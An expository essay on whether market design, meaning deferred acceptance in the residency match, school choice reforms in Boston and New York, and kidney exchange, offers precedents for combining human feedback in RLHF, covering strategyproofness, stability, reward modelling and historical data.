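# School choice, the residency match and kidney exchange as precedents for collecting human feedback to align AI

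## The argument from precedent and the ideas it uses

Market design is the branch of economics that designs practical rules for allocation, often without prices. Its best-known systems assign pupils to public schools, new doctors to hospital training posts (residencies) and donated kidneys to patients. In the school and residency systems, people submit rankings. In kidney exchange, hospitals submit medical data about patients and donors. A fixed procedure, which economists call a mechanism, then turns these reports into an assignment. Some of the mechanisms in use have the unusual property that no applicant can get a better result by lying about their preferences.

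Developers of AI systems also collect preferences and combine them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs of a model, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they preferred. People disagree about how a model should behave, so any training procedure has to reconcile their answers. Social choice, the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, offers candidate rules. The record of market design looks like evidence that formal rules like these can work in practice.

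1. Formal rules for combining preferences have worked at scale, in school assignment, the residency match and kidney exchange.
2. Some of those rules made it safe for people to report their true preferences.
3. The people who run these systems, and the people who depend on them, accepted the rules.
4. So rules of a similar kind should guide how developers combine human feedback on AI.

The second and third premises carry most of the weight. Bad rules can also run for decades, so wide use alone would prove little.

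### Who makes the argument

The four steps together are a reconstruction. Different authors supply different pieces of it, usually with narrower claims.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for bringing social choice into AI training. The position paper, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, argues that social choice should inform which people give feedback, what form the feedback takes and how developers combine it. It lists three expected benefits: a fairer system, because more people have a say; more accurate feedback on questions of fact; and "broader buy-in into the system". It supports the claim about accuracy by citing a literature on voting as a way of finding the truth, but gives no evidence for the claim about buy-in, which appears in the introduction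 and again in the closing impact statement.

The paper also does not rely on market design. It never mentions school assignment or the residency match. It mentions kidneys twice, citing studies that asked people for moral judgements about allocation. One is an example of recruiting respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The other found that people can become indecisive when their answers have moral implications. Slides that Conitzer (2023) prepared for a school on computational social choice also use kidney exchange mainly as a setting for eliciting moral judgements. Conitzer and colleagues are close to pessimistic about truthful reporting. They accept that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a false vote, so it would be wrong to attribute the second premise to them.

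Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, come nearer to the argument from precedent. They want their field, which studies the algorithms behind collective decisions, to build and deploy more systems. In a footnote, they place school choice and kidney exchange outside the field as they define it, because the applied work there grew up largely in separate communities and started from concrete problems. They call this work "role models" for the same reason. They also list standard RLHF among procedures with known faults, since it amounts to an old points-based voting rule, the Borda count, and has that rule's weaknesses. The paper therefore covers both the precedents and the AI problem, but Baumeister and colleagues want to copy a way of working, from a real problem through design and testing to use. That is a much weaker claim than saying that the properties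 of a school assignment rule would still hold in AI training.

An older example is Peters's *Economic Design for Effective Altruism* (2017), an essay for economists about helping people who try to do as much good as possible. It calls kidney exchange "a notable success story" and, a few paragraphs away, proposes research on combining different moral views, with the design of advanced AI as one application. It does not use truthful reporting to link the two. Peters reports the philosopher William MacAskill's view that misreporting is no concern when a single person is torn between moral theories, because theories are not strategic actors. That reasoning does not extend to people who give feedback on AI, since they can act strategically.

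The *mechanism design* reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, cites all three market-design cases and lists an announcement for a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety. This is more an association of topics than an argument.

Critics have also drawn the connection explicitly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) put kidney exchange, school choice and RLHF in one column of a table, as examples of an approach that represents what people care about through preference orderings or utility functions. They argue against using this approach to align AI and institutions generally, though they call doing so "tempting" because the approach has served to design markets, democratic institutions and AI systems. Their objection is that an ordering records that someone prefers A to B but not why, so a considered value looks the same as a habit or a response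 to social pressure. This objection seems stronger for AI training than for school assignment. A school district needs to know which seat a family wants and can ignore the reasons, but a model has to extend people's comparisons to requests those comparisons didn't cover, and there the reasons matter.

Market designers themselves supply the evidence for the early premises. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Working Group Report* credits a line of studies with helping to raise the number of transplants through paired exchange more than a hundredfold, to over 1,000 a year. Although this figure comes from the profession that did the work, it is a count of operations and not a matter of opinion. More than 90,000 patients in the United States are waiting for a kidney. On acceptance, the economist Tayfun Sönmez draws on both school choice and kidney exchange in *Minimalist Market Design*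 (2024), which recommends that reformers build on the policy objectives that stakeholders already hold. In Sönmez's view, acceptance depends on how reformers choose and present a rule, as well as on the rule's formal properties.

### Mechanisms and truthful reporting

A mechanism, in general terms, is a rule that turns people's reports, such as rankings or ratings, into an outcome. Suppose that person $i$ has true preferences $\theta_i$, and write $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. The mechanism $f$ takes all the reports and returns an outcome, and $u_i$ measures how good that outcome is for person $i$ by their true preferences. The mechanism is strategyproof if

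$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\big)$$

for every person $i$, every possible true preference $\theta_i$, every false report $\theta_i'$ and every set of reports $\theta_{-i}$ from the others. In words: whatever the others report, telling the truth gets you a result at least as good as any lie would. You don't have to guess what the others will do, and being well informed or cunning gains you nothing.

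A mechanism can satisfy the inequality and still produce a bad outcome. For example, a rule that ignores all the reports and always returns the same answer satisfies it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) state the condition for a single AI model that affects many people. To exclude such rules, they also require unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same preferences, the mechanism must choose what is best by those preferences. Their version of the inequality compares expected results because they allow mechanisms that use chance.

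They also give an equivalent description of strategyproofness that is easier to picture. Other people's reports in effect determine a menu of possible outcomes for each person, and the mechanism picks the one that the person's own report ranks highest. A lie cannot add anything to the menu, so it can only make the mechanism pick something the person likes less.

Conitzer and colleagues give a small example of how the condition fails in AI feedback. Three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the average. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5. A rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to 3, so this person benefits from exaggerating. If the developer instead takes the median, the middle rating, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof here provided that each rater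 only wants the final score to be as close as possible to the one they think is right.

### One result each, or one for everyone

A matching assigns people to places or partners, and different people can get different results. In school choice, for example, two pupils can get seats at different schools. A social choice function, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines it, takes everyone's ranking of the alternatives and picks a single winner. That outcome applies to everyone, including those who ranked it last.

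Choosing a model to serve many people is a social choice problem. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, one list of numbers $\psi$, the model's impact, summarises how its choices affect people's welfare. Person $n$'s welfare is $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$, that person's preferences multiplied by the impact. The impact has no subscript $n$ because it is the same for everyone. In a school assignment, the outcome would need a subscript because each pupil has their own seat.

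Developers could partly avoid this problem by giving different people different models. Conitzer and colleagues compare the idea to a dinner party that splits between two restaurants instead of making a minority eat somewhere it dislikes. They also see drawbacks: separate systems may divide people needlessly, a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and AI systems with different goals may come into conflict.

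Another difficulty is that people can have what *Aggregation* calls "nosy" preferences, which are preferences about what other people receive. Someone who wants no chatbot to give out instructions for building a bomb gains little from a personal chatbot that refuses, because the wish is about everyone else's chatbot. The textbook notes that most classical theory assumes private preferences, while nosy ones are everywhere in AI alignment and content moderation. School assignment can involve nosy preferences too, since a family may care who else attends a school, but the standard models of matching ignore them, and the models' guarantees of truthfulness depend on this simplification.

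### How human comparisons train a model

RLHF has four steps: comparisons, a reward model, optimisation and deployment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

The process starts when a labeler, a person whose judgements the developer uses in training, sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and indicates which is better. Labelers need not be the people the model will affect, whereas in school assignment families rank schools for their own children. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where researchers and developers have recruited labelers.

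The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of comparisons favour the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. If these are the only two responses and 60% of comparisons favour $y$, its fitted lead is about 0.41. The lead would be the same whether all the labelers were wavering or two camps held firm and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that this procedure treats conflicting preferences as noise around a common truth, when they may be real disagreement about values.

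Optimisation comes next. The developer adjusts the main model, written $\pi$, to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the ideal case the result is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Take the 60–40 split again. With $\beta=1$, optimisation multiplies the odds of the model giving $y$ rather than $y'$ by 1.5. With $\beta=5$ it multiplies them by about 7.6. A modest majority among labelers can thus become a strong habit in the model, and so can a small error in how the developer combined their views.

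Finally, the developer deploys the model, which answers prompts that no labeler saw, with responses that no labeler compared, for people who never took part. A school district's mechanism produces the assignment itself, whereas in RLHF the combined preferences are only an intermediate product. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good formal properties need not lead to a finished model that shares them. A proof that some way of combining feedback is strategyproof would therefore cover only some of the steps between a labeler's answer and the model's behaviour.

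How much developers still rely on human comparisons is less clear. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the primary strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making language models more capable and controllable, and in August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues still called it the standard approach to aligning frontier models. Developers now use other training signals alongside it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare responses. Edelman and colleagues describe a broader shift towards stating values in plain text, with OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as another example. Developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

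Training a model with a constitution or checkable rewards does not remove the problem of disagreement. Someone has to choose the constitution's principles, and Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the product of combining preferences, "one level up". Checkable rewards leave less to disagree about, but only for tasks with checkable answers. If labelers' comparisons shape less of a model's behaviour than they once did, a better rule for combining them would change that behaviour less. A sound rule might then be more useful for drafting the principles.

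Whether the precedents help with either job depends on whether truthfulness carries over from people who rank places for themselves to people who shape one model for everybody. It also depends on whether buy-in carries over from school boards, hospitals and families to AI companies and the public affected by their models.

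## Deferred acceptance and the residency match

The best-known guarantee of truthful reporting in market design comes from the deferred acceptance algorithm. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962, in a paper about college admissions and marriage. They didn't know that American hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure to hire new doctors for about ten years.

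### The algorithm on a small example

Three students want places at three schools, A, B and C, which have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank A first, then B, then C. Student 3 ranks B first, then A, then C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3 and school B's is 2, 3, 1. School C's order doesn't affect the result.

In the version where applicants propose, each student applies to the first school on their list. A school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats, and turns the others away. Those students apply to the next school on their lists. Each school then compares the newcomers with the students it already holds and may drop someone to make room. When no school turns anyone away, the provisional places become final.

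| Round | Applications | A holds | B holds | C holds | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | 1 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to B | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to A | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to C | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |

Student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. Student 3 held B for one round, then lost it to student 2, who applied later but had higher priority. Because schools defer their decisions, student 2 risks nothing by trying for A first. Under the Boston mechanism, the subject of the next section, B would have given its seat to student 3 permanently in the first round, and student 2 would have ended up at C.

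The result is a stable matching, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their current match. Student 3 would prefer A or B, but each of those schools has someone with higher priority. In general, if a student prefers some school to their final place, they must already have applied there, and the school rejected them only because it had someone it ranked higher. The economist Alvin Roth and the matching specialist Elliott Peranson make the same point in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) when they say that no employer ever regrets a rejection.

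Some markets have more than one stable matching. Suppose hospitals X and Y each have one post. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. If the applicants propose, Ana goes to X and Ben to Y. If the hospitals propose, Ana goes to Y and Ben to X. Both matchings are stable. Gale and Shapley proved that, when there are no ties, everyone on the proposing side gets the best partner they could have in any stable matching.

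### Why applicants cannot gain by misreporting

The menu description of strategyproofness fits deferred acceptance well, and *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives a way to find each student's menu. The method runs the algorithm on all the other students, with the schools making the offers, so the student's own list doesn't affect the menu. A school is on the menu if it has a seat left over or prefers this student to one it was matched with.

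Without student 2, school A makes an offer to student 1, B ends up with student 3, and C has a free seat. A prefers student 1 to student 2, but B prefers student 2 to student 3, so student 2's menu is B and C. Applicant-proposing deferred acceptance gives student 2 the school they prefer from this menu, which is B. A false list could get student 2 into C, but no list could get them into A. Student 3's menu contains only C.

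The algorithm always gives the student their favourite school from the menu, $h$. If the schools made the offers instead, and the student refused every school until $h$ made an offer, the result would be a stable matching in which the student has $h$. Applicant-proposing deferred acceptance gives each applicant the best place they could have in any stable matching, so the student must get $h$ or something better.

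Suppose the student got a better school, $g$, which is not on the menu. That matching would still be stable if the student had listed only $g$. But if the schools then made the offers, $g$ would never make the student an offer, and the student would end up without a place. This is impossible, because Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, proved that the same applicants get places in every stable matching. So the student gets $h$. The student's list only determines which school they get from the menu, and an honest list gets them the one they like best.

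Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved a stronger result in 1981, restated in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023), that even a group of applicants cannot coordinate false lists so that every member gains. These results are hard to see from the rules. In *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) point to growing evidence that applicants misreport their preferences anyway.

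### Why the guarantee covers only one side

The example of Ana, Ben and the two hospitals shows that no stable mechanism can guarantee that nobody gains by lying. Such a mechanism must choose one of the two stable matchings. If it chooses the one the applicants prefer, hospital X can claim that it would accept only Ben. The only stable matching left then sends Ben to X and Ana to Y, which X prefers. If the mechanism chooses the matching the hospitals prefer, Ana can likewise gain by listing only X.

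When the hospitals propose, a hospital with one post can't gain by lying, but a hospital with several may. If X has a second post and everyone's preferences stay the same, the only stable matching sends Ana to X and Ben to Y, leaving X with an empty post. X could do better by again claiming that it would accept only Ben. Ana would then go to Y, which prefers her to Ben, and Ben would go to X. By honestly offering Ana a post, X had left Y free to take Ben, the doctor X wanted most. Because only one matching is stable under each of X's reports, the honest one and the false one, no rule that always produces a stable matching could have prevented this.

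This matters less in school choice when law or district policy fixes the priorities, because the schools then report no preferences they could falsify. Residency programs do rank applicants by preference, and many have several posts. Even the residency match, the standard example of truthful matching, therefore doesn't guarantee that programs do best by ranking truthfully.

### From early offers to a clearinghouse

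American hospitals began to offer internships around 1900. They had more posts than graduates to fill them, so they competed by hiring early. According to Roth, by 1939 they were making most appointments by around Christmas of the final year of medical school. By 1944 some were hiring two years before the job began, with little idea of how the student would turn out.

Medical schools ended this race in 1945 by agreeing to withhold transcripts and letters of reference until a fixed date. The problem then became how long students could hold an offer before answering. A student who had an offer from a third-choice hospital and was on the waiting list at a second choice wanted to wait, while the hospital that had made the offer wanted an answer before its other candidates took jobs elsewhere. In 1945 the associations of medical schools and hospitals gave students ten days to decide. By 1949 they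 had agreed that hospitals could have offers delivered by telegram at 12:01 a.m. and did not have to allow any particular time for a reply.

In 1950 the medical associations tested a central procedure in a trial run that assigned no real jobs. Students ranked hospitals, and hospitals sorted students into ranked groups. The procedure first matched students with their first-choice hospitals if those hospitals had put them in the top group, then went through other combinations of ranks in a set order. Students objected that it penalized them for ranking a hospital first when they were unlikely to get in. If they didn't get in, their second choice might have already filled up, even if that hospital had put them in its top group. The Boston mechanism has much the same flaw.

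The associations switched to another algorithm before the first real match, for the 1951–52 season. It repeatedly paired students with hospitals that ranked them high enough for a post, and crossed out the options that each tentative pairing had made irrelevant. Roth proved in 1984 that this algorithm always produces the matching that hospital-proposing deferred acceptance would produce from the same lists, though the two procedures don't look much alike. In the first year, hospitals offered 10,414 posts through the program and 5,681 students took part. The algorithm placed 98% of the students, 84% with their first choice.

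The organisers said that honest lists were best for everybody. Roth showed that this was wrong for students, who could never gain by misreporting their first choice but could sometimes gain by changing the rest of the list. Even so, more than 95% of eligible students and hospitals voluntarily took part in the early years, and the clearinghouse kept this algorithm, with modifications, until 1997. The residency match is therefore evidence that a mechanism can keep its support for over four decades without being strategyproof for applicants. People may still have joined because they believed honest lists were best for them, since they repeatedly read this in the official literature, but Roth mentions anecdotal evidence that many students were not convinced.

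### Why stability gets the credit

Roth attributes the system's long life to the stable matchings it produced. In an unstable matching, some student and some hospital prefer each other to the matches they were assigned, and they can find this out with a phone call. If the system is voluntary, they can ignore the official result and make their own arrangement. Once enough people do so, others have less reason to take part.

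Britain provided something close to a test. Its markets for new doctors developed the same problem of early hiring in the 1960s, and a Royal Commission recommended clearinghouses on the American model. But the American medical literature hadn't described the algorithm in detail, so each region of the National Health Service devised its own. *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets* compares seven of these regional markets. Roth (2009) reports in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* that most regions with unstable rules abandoned them, while the stable rules survived.

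Seven markets is a small sample, and the regions differed in other ways too. Roth and the economist John Kagel therefore tested two of the rules in the laboratory, Edinburgh's stable one and Newcastle's unstable one, and kept everything else the same. The difference between the rules was enough to reproduce Edinburgh's success and Newcastle's failure. However, Roth (2023) notes in *Market Design and Maintenance* that some unstable British schemes lasted, in markets with a single hospital and medical school. Perhaps it was harder there to make a private deal without anyone noticing.

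I think the evidence for stability is fairly good, at least for markets where people can easily go around the clearinghouse.

Stability supports a narrow kind of stakeholder buy-in, in which a doctor and a hospital stay because neither can find a willing partner outside the match. Feedback on a shared AI model doesn't assign anyone to a partner, so no pair could leave together, and this kind of stability has no direct counterpart.

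### How couples break the guarantees

When the match began, almost all medical students were men. As more women entered medical school, more graduates were married to each other and needed two jobs in the same area. Until 1983, each spouse submitted a separate list and the couple named one spouse to take priority. Many couples left the match and negotiated directly with hospitals, much as the theory of stability predicts. From 1983, couples could rank pairs of posts, but Roth proved that a stable matching may not exist when they do.

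A market with one couple and one single applicant shows the difficulty. The couple, Kim and Lee, want Kim at hospital A and Lee at hospital B, and would otherwise both look elsewhere. The single applicant, Max, prefers A to B. Each hospital has one post. A prefers Kim to Max, and B prefers Max to Lee.

If the couple applies first in deferred acceptance, A holds Kim and B holds Lee. Max applies to A, which rejects him because it has Kim, and then to B, which drops Lee for him. Kim then has to withdraw from A, leaving an empty post that A would rather have given to Max. But if Max moves to A, B's post becomes free, the couple applies again, A drops Max for Kim, and the cycle repeats. Every possible assignment leaves someone with a reason to move.

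With couples, the algorithm therefore loses both of its main guarantees. The argument for stability fails because an employer can regret a rejection, and the proof that applicants can safely report their true preferences fails because it relies on facts about stable matchings that no longer hold. Other links between jobs cause similar problems, as when an applicant needs a first-year post to go with a second-year one, or a program passes its unfilled posts to another program.

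### The redesign

In 1995, amid a crisis of confidence over whether the match favoured hospitals, its board commissioned a new algorithm from Roth. He and Peranson designed one based on applicants' proposals. It adds applicants one at a time, and each works down their list until a program tentatively accepts them. Anyone who loses their place to a new applicant then works down their own list.

If one member of a couple loses a place, the algorithm withdraws the other too and adds the program that now has a vacancy to a list of programs to revisit. When it returns to that program, it finds every applicant who would rather be there and whom the program would rather have than someone it holds or an empty post. Those applicants then propose again from the top of their lists. This process repairs instabilities one by one, but it can loop, as the example of Kim, Lee and Max suggests, so the algorithm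 also needs a way to detect loops.

The designers had no theorem to predict how often this would fail, so they ran experiments on lists from earlier matches. About 4% of applicants took part as couples. Adding couples after all the single applicants produced the fewest loops, and the algorithm found a stable matching every time. Later theoretical work has begun to explain why this is likely when couples are a small share of the market.

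Roth and Peranson also compared the old and new algorithms on five years of lists. They estimated upper limits on how many applicants could have gained by misreporting.

| Year | Applicants | Got a different result | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
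| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 11 | 9 |

The long-disputed choice of who should propose thus changed the result for about one applicant in a thousand. Of the 91 applicants in these five years whose result changed, 65 did better under the new algorithm and 26 did worse. In a market without couples or other links, none could have done worse. Roth and Peranson warn that the loss to each affected applicant may not be small, because a change of program can also mean a change of city.

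To find the upper limits, the researchers shortened every applicant's list by removing the program where the applicant had matched and every program ranked below it. Most applicants then went unmatched, but some did better. The researchers restored the full lists of those who hadn't gained and repeated the test until the group with shortened lists stopped shrinking. They tested only shortened lists because, in a simple market, any gain from a false list is also available from a shortened one. An applicant would need to know a great deal about other people's lists to gain this way, and someone who cut one program too many could end up without a job.

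Programs had slightly more opportunity to gain by misreporting their preferences. In 1995, for instance, at most 22 of about 3,700 could have gained by shortening their rank lists under the new algorithm, compared with 12 under the old one.

These experiments treated the submitted lists as honest. If applicants had already been gaming the system, the experiments might have found little room for further gain. Roth and Peranson checked this with artificial markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When each applicant could rank every program, the share of applicants whose results differed between stable matchings rose above 90% in a market of 1,000. It fell below 0.1% in markets of more than 10,000 when each applicant could rank only 15 programs. Real applicants' lists are short because they can attend only so many interviews. Much of the safety of honest reporting in the residency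 match therefore comes from the size of the market and the limit on interviews, and using the same algorithm in a different setting would not by itself provide that safety.

The board adopted the new algorithm in 1997, and the match has used it since 1998. By 2009, more than three dozen other labour-market clearinghouses had adopted it.

### The match in 2026

The first match, in 1952, had 10,400 posts for 6,000 graduating American students. The National Resident Matching Program's annual report, *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), records 53,373 registered applicants, of whom 48,050 submitted final lists. They competed for 44,344 posts in 6,809 programs, and the algorithm filled 41,482 of the posts (93.5%). Both partners got places in 1,113 of the 1,258 couples, only one did in 114, and neither did in 31.

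Applicants now outnumber posts, and success varies widely by background. Among final-year students at American MD-granting schools, 93.5% found a first-year post through the algorithm, compared with 56.4% of students and graduates of foreign medical schools who were not US citizens. A different stable rule would do little to narrow this gap, since in a simple market every stable matching places the same applicants. By the same theorem, a hospital that cannot fill its posts in one stable matching gets exactly the same doctors in all the others, which disappointed administrators who hoped the redesign would send more doctors to rural hospitals.

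The algorithm also doesn't control what happens before applicants submit their lists. Electronic forms have made it easy to apply to many programs, and each applicant has more reason to do so when others do. Roth describes programs that invited more people than they could interview and gave the slots to whoever replied first, much like the rushed offers of the 1940s. One proposed remedy was to fill half the posts in obstetrics and gynaecology in a separate early match. When Roth and colleagues simulated this with lists from previous years, the early match produced unstable matchings and harmed many more applicants than it helped. The proposal appears to have gone no further.

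## School assignment in Boston and New York

New York adopted deferred acceptance for its public high schools in 2003 and Boston followed in 2005, about half a century after the hospitals' clearinghouse began to use an equivalent algorithm. New York's old system had an obvious flaw, which was that it left many students without an offer from any school they had chosen. In Boston, listing your favourite school first could be a mistake, but this flaw was harder to see because the system was orderly and gave about four in five students the school they had listed first.

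### The Boston mechanism

Economists named the Boston mechanism after the city, though many other American districts used versions of it. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and gives them seats in priority order until it runs out of seats or students. These assignments are final. In the second round, each school with seats left considers the unassigned students who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

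In the previous section's example, students 1 and 2 like school A best and student 3 likes B best. If all three rank the schools honestly, student 2 ends up at C, because B gives its only seat to student 3 in the first round even though student 2 has the highest priority at B. If student 2 ranks B first instead, students 2 and 3 both apply to B in the first round, and B takes student 2.

| Rule and lists | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
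|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism, honest lists | A | C | B |
| Boston mechanism, student 2 ranks B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, honest lists | A | B | C |

Student 2's false list leads to the same matching that deferred acceptance produces from honest lists. *Allocating Students to Schools*, a survey by Che, Grenet and He (2025), describes a similar but more general result by Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez, who proved that the Boston mechanism ends in a stable matching if all families know one another's preferences and priorities and each submits the list that serves it best, given the others' lists. Che, Grenet and He think real families are unlikely to meet these conditions.

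### How Boston families ranked schools

Boston's school officials were at first sceptical that parents gamed the system. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall asking them which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

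Much of the strategic advice was in writing. In its guide for parents, the district suggested choosing less popular schools for a better chance of getting a "first choice". The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer group that met before each admissions season, described two strategies in the minutes of an October 2003 meeting. Parents could list first a school they liked that had seats to spare, or they could risk listing a popular school first and put a less popular one second as a "safe" choice.

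The district gave the researchers its records and asked them to show that such behaviour was common and that it mattered. This was difficult because the records contained only the submitted lists, not what the families really wanted. The researchers therefore looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted. They called a school overdemanded if more students ranked it first than it had seats. Such a school fills in the first round, so ranking it second is useless. Doing so also delays the student's application to the next school on the list by a round, and by then that school may be full too.

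The 2001–02 data cover 15,135 students entering kindergarten, grade 6 or grade 9. Of these, 2,910 (19%) ranked two overdemanded schools at the top. In that group, 782 (27%) went unassigned, compared with about 6% of all students. Unassigned students got no school on their list, and the district placed them by hand. The researchers reran the mechanism and found that 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had left out the second overdemanded school.

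The 63 students were only about 0.4% of the total, and 46 of them were applying to high schools. But 63 is a minimum, since the test covers one kind of error and one way of correcting it. In a separate count, which may overlap with the first, 308 students would have got a listed school by leaving out their first choice. Whether that would have been a better gamble depends on how much they wanted their first choice. Some of the 782 would have missed out under any rule, since they were applying to the schools that were hardest to get into.

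Judging by the lists, some parents also seem to have understood the system better than others. The Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second, as you would expect if most parents knew that a second-place ranking was wasted. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats, and 618 students ranked it first. Yet 536 more ranked it second and 388 ranked it third, and none of those 924 had any chance of a seat. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents interested in citywide schools lacked the support of neighbourhood groups.

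This added a fairness argument for strategyproofness. Thomas Payzant, the superintendent, told the School Committee that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005, after two years of discussion that also covered another strategyproof rule.

The change to deferred acceptance looked worse on the most visible measure, the share of students who got their stated first choice. When the researchers ran both rules on the same elementary school lists, that share was 77.9% under the Boston mechanism and 73.7% under deferred acceptance. The Boston mechanism puts first choices ahead of everything else, so it does well on this measure even when the stated first choices are false.

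### Who gained from the old rule

In the example, student 3 gets B under the Boston mechanism when student 2 is honest, but would get only C under deferred acceptance. Some families therefore gained from the old rule. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) worked out which ones, using a model with two kinds of family. Sincere families always submit their true ranking. Sophisticated families understand the rule and submit the list that works best for them given everyone else's lists.

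Pathak and Sönmez proved that the possible results are exactly the stable matchings of the same market with altered priorities. Each school's altered priorities put sophisticated students and the sincere students who rank it first at the front, followed by sincere students who rank it second, then those who rank it third, and so on. The school's original priorities determine the order only within each group. Sincere students in effect keep full priority only at their true favourite, while sophisticated students keep it at every school. If student 2 is sincere, they drop behind student 3 at B, although B's official order puts student 2 first.

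Every sophisticated student therefore does at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, if the sophisticated families settle on the result that is best for them. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the reform at a public hearing in June 2005 and asked the district to give parents more resources instead.

Some families who ranked schools sincerely gained seats under the Boston mechanism at the expense of other sincere families. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large random markets in which many students share the same priority. Among both sincere and strategic students, they found many who prefer the Boston mechanism and many who prefer deferred acceptance. The fairness argument against the Boston mechanism is better understood as an objection to rewarding inside knowledge. That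 objection could also apply to feedback on AI if some groups learned how their ratings affected a model and others did not.

### New York's old system and its replacement

Before the reform, New York's eighth-graders applied to five of more than 600 high school programs. A student could receive several offers but could accept only one and hold one place on a waiting list. After three rounds of offers and replies, the city placed most of the remaining students by hand at schools close to their homes.

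Popular students collected several offers while others waited, and three rounds were too few for the declined offers to reach those still waiting. Economists call this congestion. Among students who applied outside their neighbourhood, it was not unusual for up to 45% to be rejected by every school they had chosen, according to a 2003 report in the *New York Times*. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), who helped to design the new system, quote the report in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*.

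Schools also gamed the process. A deputy chancellor described how a school with room for 100 new students might declare only 40 seats and fill the other 60 privately. Some schools favoured students who had ranked them first or second, and the city published this preference in its school directory, so families faced much the same dilemma as in Boston.

New York officials contacted the economists because they knew about the residency match. New York is therefore an example of a precedent from one field being applied in another, which the argument about AI also requires. The two problems were similar, since both involve assigning individual places and in both some of the institutions rank applicants. Even so, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth write that the existing theory was not enough. It mostly assumed that hospitals and schools rank applicants without ties, whereas many New York schools gave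 thousands of applicants equal priority. The designers had to settle several questions with simulations and small examples, and proved the relevant theorems later.

The new system began in 2003–04 and matched over 90,000 students a year. Each student could rank up to 12 programs and received a single offer from the main match. (The city's specialised high schools, which admit students mainly by an entrance test, kept a separate process.) Some programs ranked their applicants, others used the city's priorities, and many did both for different seats. Students and programs did not see each other's lists.

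One of the main decisions was how to break ties. Officials thought it fairer to give each student a new lottery number at every program, so that one bad draw would not hurt the student's chances at all of them. The economists recommended a single number per student. In simulations with the 2006–07 lists, an average of 32,105 students got their first choice with a single number, compared with 29,850 with separate numbers. The single number also left slightly more students unassigned, 5,613 compared with 5,427. The city had already decided to use a single number because of a similar simulation with the first year's lists.

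The share of students who got their first choice rose from 40.2% in 2003–04 to 46.5% in 2006–07, with no further change to the algorithm. This may be partly because schools stopped hiding seats. Townsend Harris, one of the most selective schools, admitted 216 students through the match in the first year and 346 in the fourth. The designers also mention high school fairs and more experienced guidance counsellors, but do not try to separate these causes.

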